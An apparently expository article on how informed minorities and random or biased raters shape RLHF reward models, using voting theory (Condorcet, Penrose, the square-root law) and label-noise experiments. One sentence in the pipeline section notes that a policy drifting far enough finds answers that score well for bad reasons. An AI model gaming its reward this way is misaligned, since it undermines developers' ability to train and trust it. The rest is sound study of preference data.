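# Informed minorities and noisy raters in preference data for reward models

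## From raters' choices to a reward model

To train a language model on human judgements, developers show a person, called a rater, annotator or labeler, two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many raters lack the knowledge that a particular prompt requires, but their choices still enter the training data.

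Suppose ten raters compare two answers to someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer is a two-sentence warning that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The other is four friendly paragraphs of reassurance about normal doses. Two of the raters, a pharmacist and a nurse, pick the warning. The other eight cannot tell which answer is right. If they pick at random, they split four to four on average, and the two informed votes give the warning a six-to-four majority. If length and a kind tone lead six of the eight to pick the wrong answer, the warning loses by four to six, even though the pharmacist and the nurse still pick it.

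### The training pipeline

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), still describes the InstructGPT stages as the standard framework.

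Ouyang and colleagues worked with 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and with prompts that customers had mostly typed into OpenAI's interface. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, a policy is what chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and its actions are the answers it produces. Before any training on rewards, it is called the base policy. The contractors then compared several machine-written answers to each of 33,000 other prompts and indicated which they preferred.

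Each item of preference data is a comparison, in which a rater sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The chosen answer is only judged better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly discard the strength and train only on the choice. A choice the pharmacist was certain of is then recorded the same way as a layman's random guess.

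To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that gives a prompt and answer a single numerical score. In the last stage, the policy answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage without any human labels, so nobody was checking whether the reward model scored the wrong answer higher.

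A policy that drifts far enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and maximise

average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the base policy's. The number τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the base policy. For a fixed reward model, the objective has an exact solution, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score.

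### The Bradley–Terry model

Training a reward model requires a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. The usual one dates from a paper that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split. If A's score is 2.2 higher, the predicted odds that a rater prefers A are e^2.2, or about 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Because only the gap affects the prediction, scores of 3.2 and 1.0 predict the same choices as scores of 103.2 and 101.0, and comparison data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

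Fitting the model adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When A's score is 2.2 higher than B's, the loss is 0.11 for a label favouring A and 2.30 for one favouring B, so a rare dissenting label moves the scores much more than an expected one. The opposing effects of the labels balance at a difference of 2.2 if 90 labels in 100 favour A, and at 0.4 if 60 do.

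The formula does not account for who made each choice. A difference of 0.4 could mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that two raters in ten know A is right and the other eight are guessing, as in the warfarin case. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) notes that most methods treat feedback from many people as if it came from one user, even when those people differ in expertise. Liu and colleagues call this the assumption of homogeneous feedback and warn that it can bias the estimated rewards.

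### A vote and a model fit

A developer can combine raters' judgements by majority vote or by fitting the reward model to the individual labels. In a vote, several raters label the same comparison and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. When the model is fitted to individual labels, each one goes into the training data unchanged, often with only one per comparison, and labels on many similar comparisons jointly determine the model's scores.

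If only one of the ten raters sees the warfarin question, there is a 20% chance that it is the pharmacist or the nurse. Otherwise the label is a guess, and the comparison has no second label to correct it. The informed minority can correct it only through other comparisons about drug interactions, some of which will have gone to a rater who knew the answer.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers collect several labels per comparison. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, assume exactly one, because a second label would double the cost of annotation. They infer this from cost rather than from a count of what developers do, and they acknowledge that other researchers assume majority labels. They also quote the InstructGPT procedure, in which contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, all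 from one person. If that person has misunderstood the prompt, the mistake can affect all 36, so the dataset contains far fewer independent judgements than labels.

The same raters can produce quite different scores depending on whether a model is fitted to all their labels or only to the majority label for each comparison. Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability 0.7. A fit to all the labels gives a score difference of 0.85. If five such raters vote on every comparison, and err independently of one another, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and a fit to the majority labels gives 1.64, nearly double. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) derive the general result for logistic regression in *How many labelers do you have?*. A Bradley–Terry fit is an instance of logistic regression when the score is a weighted sum of features. A model fitted to majority votes reproduces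 the confidence of the majority, not that of a single rater. A fit to all the labels also improves more with each additional rater, provided that the formula describes the raters correctly. When it does not, Cheng and colleagues find that additional raters hardly improve the fit to all the labels, while a fit to majority votes keeps improving at the same modest rate.

With three or more answers to a prompt, a majority vote and a Bradley–Terry fit can rank different answers first. Suppose A beats B by 60 labels to 40 and C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 95 to 5. A wins both of its votes, but the fit gives B the top score. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the fit orders answers by their average share of wins (the Borda count in voting theory), which is 67.5% for B and 57.5% for A. If the developer first replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, A returns to the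 top. Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds for any answer that wins all its pairs. Informed minorities tend to produce narrow margins on hard pairs, and in a Bradley–Terry fit a wide margin on an easy pair can outweigh them.

### Kinds of rater and kinds of error

An informed rater picks the better answer clearly more often than chance and, in the simplest model, always. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a caution that the information may be out of date. Anyone who follows South African politics can tell which answer is better. The same person may not be able to judge the answers to the warfarin question, so it makes little sense to classify people as informed or uninformed for all comparisons. The useful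 quantity is the informed share α, the fraction of labels on a given kind of comparison that come from informed raters. In the warfarin case, α is 0.2.

A random rater picks either answer with probability one half, independently of the other raters, so he is uninformed but unbiased. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which treats a chatbot's users as its raters, gives an example. When one of two models is stronger, attentive users should favour its answers, while casual users might pick either model equally often. Because people occasionally make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model a 10% chance that the human answers at random. This caps the predicted preference at 95% however far apart the scores are.

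Researchers often describe a rater's reliability, from random to infallible, with a parameter β that multiplies the score difference between two answers. At a difference of 2.2, a rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 90% of the time, a rater with β = 0.5 picks it 75% of the time, and a rater with β = 0 picks at random. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates raters across this range, including one who is always right, and can also flip labels with a fixed probability. The parameter captures attention and skill well enough, but it cannot capture a liking for long answers, because a rater with any positive β still tends to pick the better answer.

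This liking for longer answers is a systematic bias, a tendency of raters to err in the same direction. Lambert lists verbosity, sycophancy (a preference for answers that flatter the user or agree with him), and prefix bias, where the opening words of an answer have too much influence on the choice. The bias b is an uninformed rater's probability of picking the worse answer minus one half. If each of the eight uninformed raters of the warfarin question picks the wrong answer with probability 0.75, b is 0.25. Like α, b depends on the kind of comparison. When the longer answer is correct, the same preference for length makes uninformed raters look well informed.

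Raters can also err together without favouring any direction overall. Suppose several raters look up drugs on the same outdated web page, which leads them all to choose an answer that is too cautious about one drug and an answer that is not cautious enough about another. Such errors are correlated, meaning that several raters tend to make them on the same comparison, whether or not the errors favour one direction across all comparisons. Correlated errors do great damage to a vote, because ten raters who share a source provide little more information than one. They do much less damage when a model is fitted to a single label per comparison, because the mistakes on different drugs point in different directions and the model averages over them. Cheng and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis, since they assume that raters' labels are independent once the example is given.

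### When there is a better answer

All of these definitions assume that one of the two answers is better. That is true for a calculation, where a rater who picks the wrong sum has made a mistake, but it may not be true for a poem. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture based on the same book, Lambert shows two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better, a question on which there is no fact for a rater to know. He adds that developers use preferences precisely where no right answer exists. The notion of an informed rater is still useful, because people also ask language models medical, legal and programming questions, and a rater can be wrong about those. Disagreement over taste or values, the subject of *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), is not error.

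Even where a better answer exists, someone has to establish it. Cheng and colleagues mention a dataset of skin-lesion images in which biopsies confirm the malignant cases, while the negative cases rest on a consensus of physicians. For the negative cases, then, the standard for judging raters is itself a vote, though one among people with relevant expertise.

Political economists have long argued over the same contrast between scattered and shared error. An electorate of mostly ignorant voters can still choose well if their errors cancel out, a result known as the Miracle of Aggregation. Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, argues that the miracle fails because voters' errors are systematic. His earlier essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006) cites a survey in which 41% of Americans placed foreign aid among the two largest areas of the federal budget, and 14%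 placed Social Security there. People who were only guessing would have spread their answers more evenly.

A developer who trains a reward model on a mixed crowd of raters also needs to know how many random raters a small informed group can outweigh, and what the model learns when everyone else's errors lean in the same direction.

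## How many random raters a small informed group can outweigh

With two informed raters and eight random ones, the six-to-four majority in the warfarin vote is only the average result. The eight random raters can vote in 256 equally likely ways. The warning wins in 163 of them, ties in 56 and loses in 37. If a coin toss settles the ties, the warning wins about 75% of the time.

With the same mixture of raters, the majority is right much more often in a larger vote. With 20 informed raters and 80 random ones, the informed share α is still 0.2, but the majority is right about 99% of the time.

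### The square-root law

Suppose k informed raters who are always right and n random raters vote on one comparison. Each vote for the better answer counts as +1 and each vote for the worse one as −1, so the better answer wins when the total is positive. The informed raters contribute k. A random vote is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean zero and variance one. Because random raters choose independently, the variances of their votes add up to n, and their total has mean zero and standard deviation √n.

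Once there are a few dozen random raters, this sum closely follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The worse answer wins only if the random votes add up to less than −k, a point k/√n standard deviations below their mean. Therefore

P(majority is right) ≈ Φ(k/√n)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Φ is 50% at zero, 84% at 1, 95% at 1.645 and 99.9% at 3. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, k/√n must be at least 1.645, so the number of random raters can be as large as

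n = (k / 1.645)²

| Informed raters | Random raters they outweigh at 95% | Informed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 21% |
| 100 | 3,700 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 370,000 | 0.27% |

An informed group that grows tenfold can outweigh a hundred times as many random raters. Among 3,700 random raters, one answer typically leads the other by about 61 votes by chance, and 100 informed votes are usually enough to overcome that lead. Among 370,000, the typical lead is only about 610, which 1,000 informed votes can usually overcome. The informed group can therefore be a much smaller share of a large crowd than of a small one.

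The better answer wins by a small margin. It gets 51.3% of the votes on average with 100 informed raters and 3,700 random ones, and 50.1% with 1,000 informed raters and 370,000 random ones. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the raters had no preference.

A developer who wants the majority to be right 99% of the time needs k/√n to be 2.326. This halves the number of random raters that 100 informed raters can outweigh, to about 1,850. Against 10,000 random raters, the same 100 produce the right majority 84% of the time, and against a million, 54% of the time. Random raters add no information however many there are, so a developer who could recognise them would do better to leave them out.

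### Informed raters who make mistakes

Real experts misread questions and disagree with each other. Suppose each informed rater is right with probability q, independently of the others. Her vote then has a mean of 2q − 1 and a variance of 4q(1 − q), and the probability of a right majority becomes

Φ( k(2q − 1) / √(n + 4kq(1 − q)) )

With k = 100 and q = 0.8, the informed raters provide an average lead of 60 votes instead of 100, and their mistakes add 64 to the variance. At 95% confidence, they can outweigh about 1,270 random raters, and the informed share needed rises from 2.6% to 7.3%.

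In a large crowd, random votes account for most of the variance, so the number of random raters that the group can outweigh is roughly proportional to (2q − 1)². Before allowing for the variance that the informed raters add, a group whose members are right 80% of the time can outweigh 36% as many random raters as an infallible group, and one whose members are right 60% of the time can outweigh 4% as many. Once that variance is included, 100 raters who are right 60% of the time can outweigh only about 50 random ones. Someone who is slightly better than chance counts as informed under the loose definition, but a small group of such people can outweigh very few random raters.

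### Small panels

The approximation is good at the sizes in the table. For 10 informed raters and 37 random ones, an exact count of the possible votes gives 95.1%. It is less accurate with only a few raters, because a single vote matters more. For three informed and three random raters, the formula gives a 95.8% chance of a right result, but the true figure is 93.75%, with ties again decided by a coin flip. When the informed raters outnumber the random ones, they cannot lose, but the formula still gives them some chance of losing.

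The formula is also unreliable for very rare failures. Ten informed raters lose to eleven random ones only if all eleven pick the worse answer, which has a 1 in 2,048 chance of happening. The formula predicts about 1 in 780 because it uses a bell curve, which has no upper limit, while eleven raters can produce a margin of at most eleven votes.

Small panels need a much larger informed share. In a panel of five with two informed raters, the majority is right 87.5% of the time, so a 95% standard requires three informed raters, who are a majority by themselves. A panel of ten requires five. The informed share can fall to a few percent only when hundreds or thousands of people vote on the same comparison, and developers have little reason to pay for that many labels. With a single label per comparison, the label is right with probability (1 + α)/2, where α is the informed share. This is 51.3%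 when α is 2.6%. A small informed group can then outweigh the random raters only if labels are pooled across similar comparisons, which is what fitting a reward model does.

The number of informed raters also varies from panel to panel. A developer who draws ten people from a pool where 20% are informed will sometimes get four informed raters and sometimes none. Each label is right with probability 0.6, and the majority is right 73% of the time, slightly less than the 75% for a panel with exactly two informed members. Miller, a political scientist, gives the general result in *Individual Errors and Collective Performance* (1994). He compares a "black and white" group, in which a fraction F always chooses correctly and everyone else guesses, with an "all gray" group, in which everyone is right with probability ½(1 + F). The two groups have the same average competence, but the black and white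 group does at least slightly better because its informed members add no noise.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions. His jury theorem concerns a group in which every member is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, state it in three parts. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, a larger group does worse, and the probability approaches 0. If p is exactly one half, a group of any size is no better than a coin toss. When p is above one half, the improvement can be fast. If 13 people are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right in more than 99% of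 cases.

Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members shows why one half is the dividing line. The newcomers can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them side with the losers. In such a split, all but one of the original votes cancel, and the remaining vote decides. That vote is wrong with probability 1 − p, and both newcomers are right with probability p², so they correct a mistake with probability p²(1 − p). Likewise, they overturn a correct result with probability p(1 − p)². The ratio of the first probability to the second is p/(1 − p), so the newcomers do more good than harm exactly when p exceeds one half.

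Voting amplifies whatever tendency the members have, including a tendency to be wrong. A majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time if each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. For voting to improve accuracy, Miller writes, there must be no systematically misleading cues that make people more likely to choose incorrectly than correctly.

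A mixed crowd of raters does not satisfy Condorcet's assumption that everyone is equally competent. Grofman and colleagues report a more general theorem that if average competence stays above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, however unevenly competence is spread. With an informed share of α and random raters for the rest, average competence is ½ + α/2, so any fixed share, even one in a thousand, is enough in a large enough crowd. A fixed number of informed raters is not enough, because their share shrinks as the crowd grows and the majority's accuracy falls back towards one half. Between these two cases, the square-root law gives the rate at which the informed group must grow to keep its influence.

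The theorem about averages can mislead when the group is small. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, one voter is always right and two others are each right 28% of the time. Their average competence is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the voter who is always right needs at least one of the other two to agree.

The same survey includes a result showing that a group can improve by adding people who are less competent than its current average member, but only if the newcomers' average competence is above one half. Its originator summarised this as "Stupidity Can Sometimes Be Offset by Numbers". Rather inaccurate raters can therefore be worth recruiting, but not random ones.

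According to Grofman and colleagues, Condorcet's theorem was forgotten until Duncan Black, an economist who studied committees, rediscovered it in 1958.

### Penrose's resolute group

By then Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, had worked out how a small determined group fares in a random crowd. His 1946 paper concerned voting in a world assembly such as the newly founded United Nations. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) describe his model in *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject. A "resolute" bloc always votes together, while the other voters, an "indifferent" crowd, each vote yes or no at random. This is the two-group model without a correct answer, since Penrose wanted to know how often the bloc gets its way.

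Suppose k resolute voters face n indifferent ones. With 3 against 9, or 10 against 100, k equals the square root of n, so the ratio k/√n is 1. With 300 against 10,000, the ratio is 3, and the resolute voters almost always win.

When a bloc of 10 votes alongside 100 random raters, the square-root law gives the bloc's side an 84% chance of winning. The bloc is decisive, meaning that it determines the result whichever way it votes, only if the crowd's net lead in either direction is smaller than 10 votes. The normal approximation puts the probability of that at about 68%. In the other 32% of cases, the crowd determines the result, and because it votes at random, it favors the bloc's side half of the time. This adds 16 points to the 68%, for a total of 84%.

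The general relation is

P(the group's side wins) − ½ = ½ × P(the group is decisive)

which Felsenthal and Machover call Penrose's identity. In 1946 Penrose defined a voter's power as the left-hand side, 0.34 in this example, and in a short book of 1952 he doubled it, so that power became the probability of being decisive. For a developer the 84% is the more useful figure, since a reward model trained on the right label gains just as much when the random raters happen to supply the majority themselves. The 68% measures how much the informed group contributed.

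Penrose also had a simpler formula for small blocs, in which power is proportional to size. In a version that Lindner and Machover (2003) give in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, the probability that k votes are decisive among n single random votes is approximately

k × √(2 / (πn))

For one voter among 100 others, this formula gives 8.0%, which agrees with the exact probability that the 100 split evenly. For ten voters it gives 80%, but the true value is 68%, and for 300 over 10,000 it gives an impossible 239%. The formula treats the top of the bell curve as flat, which works only for a bloc much smaller than √n. Even for small blocs, it can fail when votes have unequal weights. Lindner and Machover construct a case in which a voter with a smaller weight than everyone else has no power if the number of other voters is odd, and as much power as any of them if it is even.

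Penrose knew that real voters are not indifferent, but in 1952 he defended the assumption that they are. He argued that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it seems to the voter. In human feedback, the assumption is more plausible for some comparisons than for others. Raters who have no idea whether a drug dose is right may well guess, but only if nothing else about the two answers makes them prefer one.

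His work had little influence either. Felsenthal and Machover find that mainstream writers on voting power hardly mentioned him until the late 1990s. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented some of the main ideas in 1965, and the measure of decisiveness is usually named after him.

### The miracle of aggregation

Political scientists arrived at the same mathematics while trying to explain election results. Surveys repeatedly find that most voters know little about politics, yet electorates often seem to choose as if they knew more. Philip Converse, and later Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, discussed the Miracle of Aggregation, the explanation that Caplan disputes.

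Miller's black and white group is the purest case of the miracle, and a survey from the 1984 presidential election provides a real example. Asked to place Ronald Reagan on a scale from liberal to conservative, 57% of respondents put him on the conservative side and 18% on the liberal side, while the rest chose the middle or gave no placement. If the 18% were all guessing, about as many guessers should have chosen the conservative side by luck, which leaves roughly 39% of respondents who knew. This estimate is rough because, as Miller points out, an extreme conservative could place Reagan on the liberal side and still judge correctly that his opponent, Walter Mondale, was further left.

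He also tested the effect on his own students, using 127 multiple-choice tests he had given over about twenty years. For each test, he created an imaginary student who answered every question the way most real students had. The average student answered 62% of the questions correctly, and the imaginary student answered 87%. The imaginary student beat the class average on all 127 tests, though the best real student usually did better still, averaging 92%.

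A small informed group prevails more easily when there are more than two options, because the wrong guesses are split among several answers instead of all going to the same one, as they do in a comparison of two answers. If 10% of a class know the answer to a four-option question and the others guess evenly, the right option gets 32.5% of the choices and each wrong one gets 22.5%.

The students' errors were not spread evenly. Some questions had an attractive wrong option that drew far more than its share of answers, and when Miller repeated those questions in later semesters, new students chose the same option. The crowd still did well across a whole test. Similarly, a reward model trained on preference data can score well overall while learning to prefer mistaken answers in the kinds of comparison where they are more attractive.

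The miracle of aggregation also depends on the random raters guessing independently. Suppose they come in groups of ten, and each group copies one member's guess. Each rater is still equally likely to choose either answer, but the variance of the sum of their n votes rises from n to 10n. At 95% confidence, 100 informed raters can then outweigh only about 370 random raters, instead of about 3,700.

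### Consistency without knowledge

The derivation assumes only that k people vote the same way while everyone else votes at random, so the small group doesn't have to be right. If 100 raters consistently pick the worse answer, whether because they misunderstood the instructions or because they mean harm, they outweigh 3,700 random raters just as 100 experts would, and the worse answer wins 95% of the time.

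When two consistent groups oppose each other, only the difference in their sizes counts. If 100 raters always pick the better answer and 60 always pick the worse one, the informed side leads by 40 votes and can outweigh about 590 random raters, compared with 3,700 if the 60 were absent. If the mistaken group also has 100 members, the two groups cancel out and the random raters decide the result.

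A developer cannot tell from the vote totals which kind of group won. A majority of 51.3% in a crowd of 3,800 could come from 100 pharmacists or from 100 people who all believe the same false rumour about a drug. To find out, the developer needs evidence other than the votes on that comparison, such as gold comparisons, where the better answer is already known.

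## What random labels do to a trained reward model

A reward model has far fewer labels per answer to learn from than a vote would need. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts preference datasets with a chatbot arena, a website where users' votes rank whole language models. The arena it describes had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels. Estimating a separate score for every answer would take at least on the order of N log N labels.

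A reward model computes every score from features of the text, using the same parameters for all answers. Training on a label for one comparison therefore also changes the scores in similar comparisons, and random errors can cancel across them even if no two raters judge the same pair.

### Averaging without a vote

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons about drug interactions, each covering a different pair of drugs and labelled once. In every comparison, one answer warns of a real danger and the other denies it. The model has one parameter, w, the score it adds for the warning. Informed raters supply a share α = 0.1 of the labels and pick the warning with probability p = 0.9, so about 90 of their 100 labels favour the warning. The other 900 labels are random and split about 450 to 450. In total, about 540 labels favour the warning and 460 oppose it.

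During training, each label pushes w towards the rater's choice by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave the other choice. When w is zero, all the pushes are equal, so the 460 downward pushes cancel 460 of the upward ones and the remaining 80 raise w. As w grows, the upward pushes weaken and the downward ones strengthen, until they balance at a predicted preference of 0.54 for the warning. The count of 540 typically varies by about 16 labels between such datasets and rarely falls below 500, so the model ends up preferring the warning in more than 99% of them.

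### How the scores shrink

In general, a label favours the better answer with probability

αp + (1 − α)/2 = ½ + α(p − ½)

This probability is above one half whenever p is, for any positive α, so random raters alone never reverse the preference, but they do bring it closer to an even split. Informed raters by themselves would produce a score difference of 2.20, the log-odds of 0.9. At α = 0.1 the difference is 0.16, the log-odds of 0.54. The smaller difference correctly predicts what the next rater from this crowd will choose, but it greatly understates how sure the informed raters are.

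Random labels shrink large score differences proportionally more than small ones. At α = 0.1, a true difference of 0.4 falls to 0.04, about a tenth. A difference of 2.2 falls to 0.16, about a fourteenth, and one of 4.4 falls to 0.20, less than a twentieth. The learned difference cannot exceed 0.20, because even if informed raters always chose the better answer, raters overall would choose it only 55% of the time. An answer that informed raters choose over an alternative 99% of the time therefore scores hardly higher than one they choose over the same alternative 90% of the time.

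For some uses, it does not matter if the scores shrink evenly. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score only needs the scores to rank the answers correctly, a property that Sun and colleagues call order consistency. In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores also matters because they are weighed against a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The developer can offset an even shrinkage by lowering τ, the weight on that penalty.

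Small differences in score are also easier to get wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests this with two sets of true scores that rank the answers identically, one of them evenly spaced so that no two answers are close together. Models trained on the evenly spaced set were more accurate, mostly on the pairs that were closest in the other set, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. Random raters push the scores in every pair closer together, so an otherwise harmless estimation error can reverse their order.

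Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the noisy labels also orders nearly all pairs correctly, if the raters meet three conditions. They must never be worse than chance, they must be more likely to be right when the true score difference is larger, and they must be right more than 90% of the time on most comparisons. The guarantee does not apply to the crowd with α = 0.1, where even a perfect model would agree with only 54% of the labels.

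*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about a classifier with K classes and labels that are wrong at a fixed rate, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes. Such noise keeps the classes in their true order of probability as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is one half for two classes and nine tenths for ten. This is because, as in the mixture formula, a class with a higher true probability always has a higher probability under the noisy labels. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that converges to the true frequencies of the labels.

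### The price in labels

With limited data, the informed labels have to outweigh the chance fluctuations of the random ones. If labels count as +1 or −1, as the votes did, the average label is m = 2α(p − ½), and its variance is 1 − m². For N labels to have the right sign in total with 95% confidence, their average lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

N = 1.645² × (1 − m²) / m²

For small α this is close to 4.2/α² when p is 0.9. Halving the informed share quadruples the number of labels needed.

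| Informed share α | Labels favouring the better answer | Score difference | Labels needed | Informed labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.85 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.32 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.16 | 420 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.08 | 1,700 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 50.4% | 0.016 | 42,000 | 420 |

The last column again follows the square-root law. Three labels from informed raters alone would give the right majority 97% of the time, about as often as 420 labels from the crowd in which one rater in ten is informed. Those 420 labels establish little more than the sign of the score difference, because the estimate could easily come out at 0.06 or 0.26 instead of 0.16.

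Most experiments flip labels instead of adding random raters, but one converts easily into the other. A random choice agrees with the original label half the time, so flipping a fraction ε of the labels has the same effect as replacing a fraction 2ε with random choices, which leaves an informed share of α = 1 − 2ε. Flipping 30% of the labels corresponds to α = 0.4, flipping 40% to α = 0.2, and flipping 50% leaves no information. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which studies how to infer a decision maker's priorities from comparisons, proves that a number of labels proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 1/α², is enough when a known fraction ε is wrong.

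### Topics with few informed raters

Differences in α between topics distort the reward model's scores, and collecting more labels does not correct this. Suppose half the labels on everyday programming questions come from informed raters, but only one in twenty on drug interactions. Informed raters pick the better answer 90% of the time on both topics. The model learns a score difference of 0.85 for programming and 0.08 for drugs, so it scores right and wrong answers about drugs almost equally. More labels only make the estimate of 0.08 more precise, and lowering τ does not help because it magnifies both differences by the same factor.

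Random labels can also shrink the score differences for two qualities of an answer by different amounts, which can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose informed raters prefer a correct drug warning to a wrong one 90% of the time, a score difference of 2.20, and a well organised answer to a rambling one 75% of the time, a difference of 1.10. They would then favour a correct but rambling answer over a wrong but well organised one by 1.10. Now suppose that only half of all raters can judge organisation, only one in twenty can judge the facts, and the rest guess in each case. The difference for organisation falls to 0.51 and the difference for correctness to 0.08. If the model adds up these differences, it scores the wrong answer 0.43 higher, even though no rater is systematically biased.

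### A hundred random labels for every correct one

The best-known demonstration that neural networks can average out random labels predates their use on human preferences. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding up to 100 random labels for every correct one. At 100 to 1, a convolutional network still recognised 91% of the test digits, and a much simpler perceptron 40%. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, the best network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one.

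In most of these experiments, the same images received both correct and random labels, so the labels on each image acted something like a vote. Rolnick and colleagues therefore also tested random labels attached to other images. The results were nearly identical, which is good evidence that the averaging happens in the shared parameters.

The measurements also agree closely with the 1/α² rule. With ten random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed 10,000. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The informed share fell from 1/11 to 1/51, so the rule gives a factor of 21.5.

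Each training step updates the parameters using the average gradient from a batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made the network more robust to random labels. They attribute this to the gradients from random labels roughly cancelling within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as they increased the noise.

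As with multiple-choice questions, the task is easier with ten classes than with a choice between two answers. Of 101 labels, the correct digit receives 11 on average, one from the accurate label and ten from random ones, and each wrong digit receives ten. With two classes, the correct one would receive 51 and the other 50. The lead is one label in both cases, but the typical chance difference between two classes is about 4.5 labels when the random labels are spread over ten classes and 10 when they are spread over two. The correct digit must outnumber nine wrong digits instead of one, which offsets part of this advantage. The MNIST result therefore makes a reward model look somewhat more tolerant of random raters than it would be with the same mixture.

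### Flipped labels in preference data

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how flipping preference labels affects reward models. They trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy stayed roughly stable until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy.

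Those percentages make the models look more accurate than they are. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, random guessing would reach 71% of that peak, and a model that keeps 79% of it is right only 55% of the time. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback and on votes from a chatbot arena, every model kept at least 92%, a much stronger result.

The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased, as the mixture formula implies. Shen and colleagues conclude that noise lowers the model's confidence instead of reversing its predictions. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

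Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effects on accuracy and score differences separately on HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter model by only 0.9 points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. The average score difference fell much faster, halving at 16% flipped for this model and at 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model. The formula predicts halving at 19% for pairs with p = 0.9 and at 25% for very close pairs, so the smaller model roughly matches the prediction. The larger model's score difference shrank less than it would if its scores matched the label frequencies, and the formula does not explain why.

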